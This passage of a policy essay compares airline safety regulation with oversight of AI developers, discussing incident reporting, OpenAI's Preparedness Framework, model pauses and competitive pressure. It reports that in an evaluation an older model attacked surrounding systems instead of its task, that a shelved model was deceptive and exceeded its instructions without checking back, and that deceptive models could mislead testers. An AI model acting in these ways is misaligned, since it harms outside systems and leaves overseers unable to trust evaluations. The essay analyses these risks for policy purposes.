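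Counting AI incidents will be difficult even if companies are legally required to report them. Airlines reported far fewer near-collisions after the FAA stopped protecting those that reported them. The number of AI incident reports could depend just as much on how the companies that file them are treated. AI also has no obvious equivalent of accidents per departure for comparing large companies with small ones.

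AI technology is also much less settled than aviation was. Airlines flew the same types of jet for decades, so mechanics and inspectors learned how those planes failed. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. Axios notes that most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

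A plane crash mainly kills the airline's own customers and crew, which gives the airline a strong reason to prevent it. Many of the worst harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, would fall on outsiders. AI companies are more like trucking companies in this respect. Trucking companies still became safer after deregulation, though under tighter safety rules.

The FAA can stop an airline from flying. California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is little to a company worth hundreds of billions. The EU's AI Act is stronger on paper, because the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the company if it refuses. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The company's *Preparedness Framework* lets its leadership reject that advice, although a board committee oversees the decision.

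### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has more than once delayed a product that was nearly ready, which no AI company would do if the industry were in a simple race to the bottom. Seetharaman reports that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes a narrower pause, in "certain frontier training".

In August OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that Astra reached that level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems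 without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra safe enough to release with stronger safeguards. One of its tests, based on the Hugging Face attack, checked whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, and its product release depended on the outcome.

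OpenAI then confirmed, on 28 September, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is good evidence that safety concerns can override the pressure to release, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it lost less by cancelling an upgrade than it would have by cancelling its only new model. Cancelled models also make news, while a company that quietly relaxed its standards and released a model might attract no attention until something went wrong.

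When OpenAI paused in August, its main rival, Anthropic, did not. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if the safeguards in its safety report were followed. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a company that slows down alone risks falling behind, the outcome worth only 1 in the table above.

All the leading developers have signed a letter about "pacing" AI development. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, reads this as allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Askell and colleagues give two examples of voluntary agreements. The US nuclear industry has its own inspection body, backed by an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. The chemical industry's safety programme lacks that backing and has a poorer reputation. Because federal review of AI is still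 voluntary, the pacing letter looks more like the chemical industry's programme.

### Pressure to release

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the April 2025 version of the framework, says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so this clause may change.

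An airline could not use its rivals' carelessness to justify skipping required maintenance, because the FAA's minimum applies whatever they do. The argument is also weaker for airlines in principle, because a careful airline protects its own passengers even if another airline is careless. An AI company that withholds a dangerous tool, by contrast, may protect few people if a rival's model already gives criminals a similar one. But this applies only to misuse. If models might attack other systems on their own, each additional unsafe model adds danger, just as each badly maintained plane does.

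Investors also put pressure on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of efforts like OpenAI's pause would depend partly on "market pressures". Shareholders might push for faster releases, but they would also lose money in a scandal. The airline research does not settle which incentive is stronger. Airlines' share prices fell after fatal crashes, but the losses were too small to justify the expense of many precautions.

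Employees may push AI companies toward caution. Freedman thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Several senior people in safety and ethics had already left, which could mean fewer remain to object.

### What AI policy could borrow

None of the airline studies measured anything about AI, so any lesson for AI policy from the airline record rests on analogy. Three modest suggestions seem reasonable.

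Regulators could pay extra attention to AI companies that are new or short of money. Inexperience and financial trouble sometimes went with more accidents at airlines, especially small ones, and both are easier to observe than a company's safety culture. But the most capable AI models come mainly from the largest developers, whereas a small airline's jet is about as dangerous in a crash as a large airline's. OpenAI was one of the best-funded AI companies when it built Astra, the first model it classed as critical. Regulators therefore should not inspect a company less closely because it is well funded.

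Governments could also hire and train inspectors before the number of companies grows. The FAA was short of inspectors after deregulation, and its new recruits needed years to become fully effective. Several generations of AI models could be released in that time. The airline record shows that unsafe companies can keep operating for months while an overstretched agency gathers evidence. Accidents did not rise during the FAA's shortage, however, so the record does not prove that a delay would be disastrous.

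The third suggestion is not to treat a good average record as proof that catastrophes are unlikely. Suppose AI companies have released 100 advanced models without a disaster. Even if each release had a 1 in 50 chance of causing one, there would be a 13 percent chance of that record. An airline making a million flights a year would discover a crash risk that high within hours. People use AI models billions of times, so companies can measure common errors very accurately, but they learn little from this about the risk of a disaster that requires rare circumstances or abilities that only the newest models have.

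### Reasons to reject the analogy

Airlines have had a good safety record since 1978, but they have competed under an established safety regulator, which AI has never had. Their record is therefore weak evidence that AI companies could compete safely without one. It also does not show that competition among AI companies will be harmful, since studies found no clear decline in airline safety after deregulation.

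Aviation also became safe by learning from disasters. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began. Each crash was terrible, but the harm was limited, and investigators could use what they learned to prevent others. Askell and colleagues warn that this wait-and-see approach is dangerous if a failure could be catastrophic or irreversible. If AI could cause harm on that scale, learning might have to start before the first serious accident.

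An aircraft also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Eastern's managers could falsify maintenance records, but inspectors could still check the planes themselves. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was deceptive. If a model can mislead the people testing it, more inspectors and tests may not give regulators the kind of evidence they get from examining a plane.
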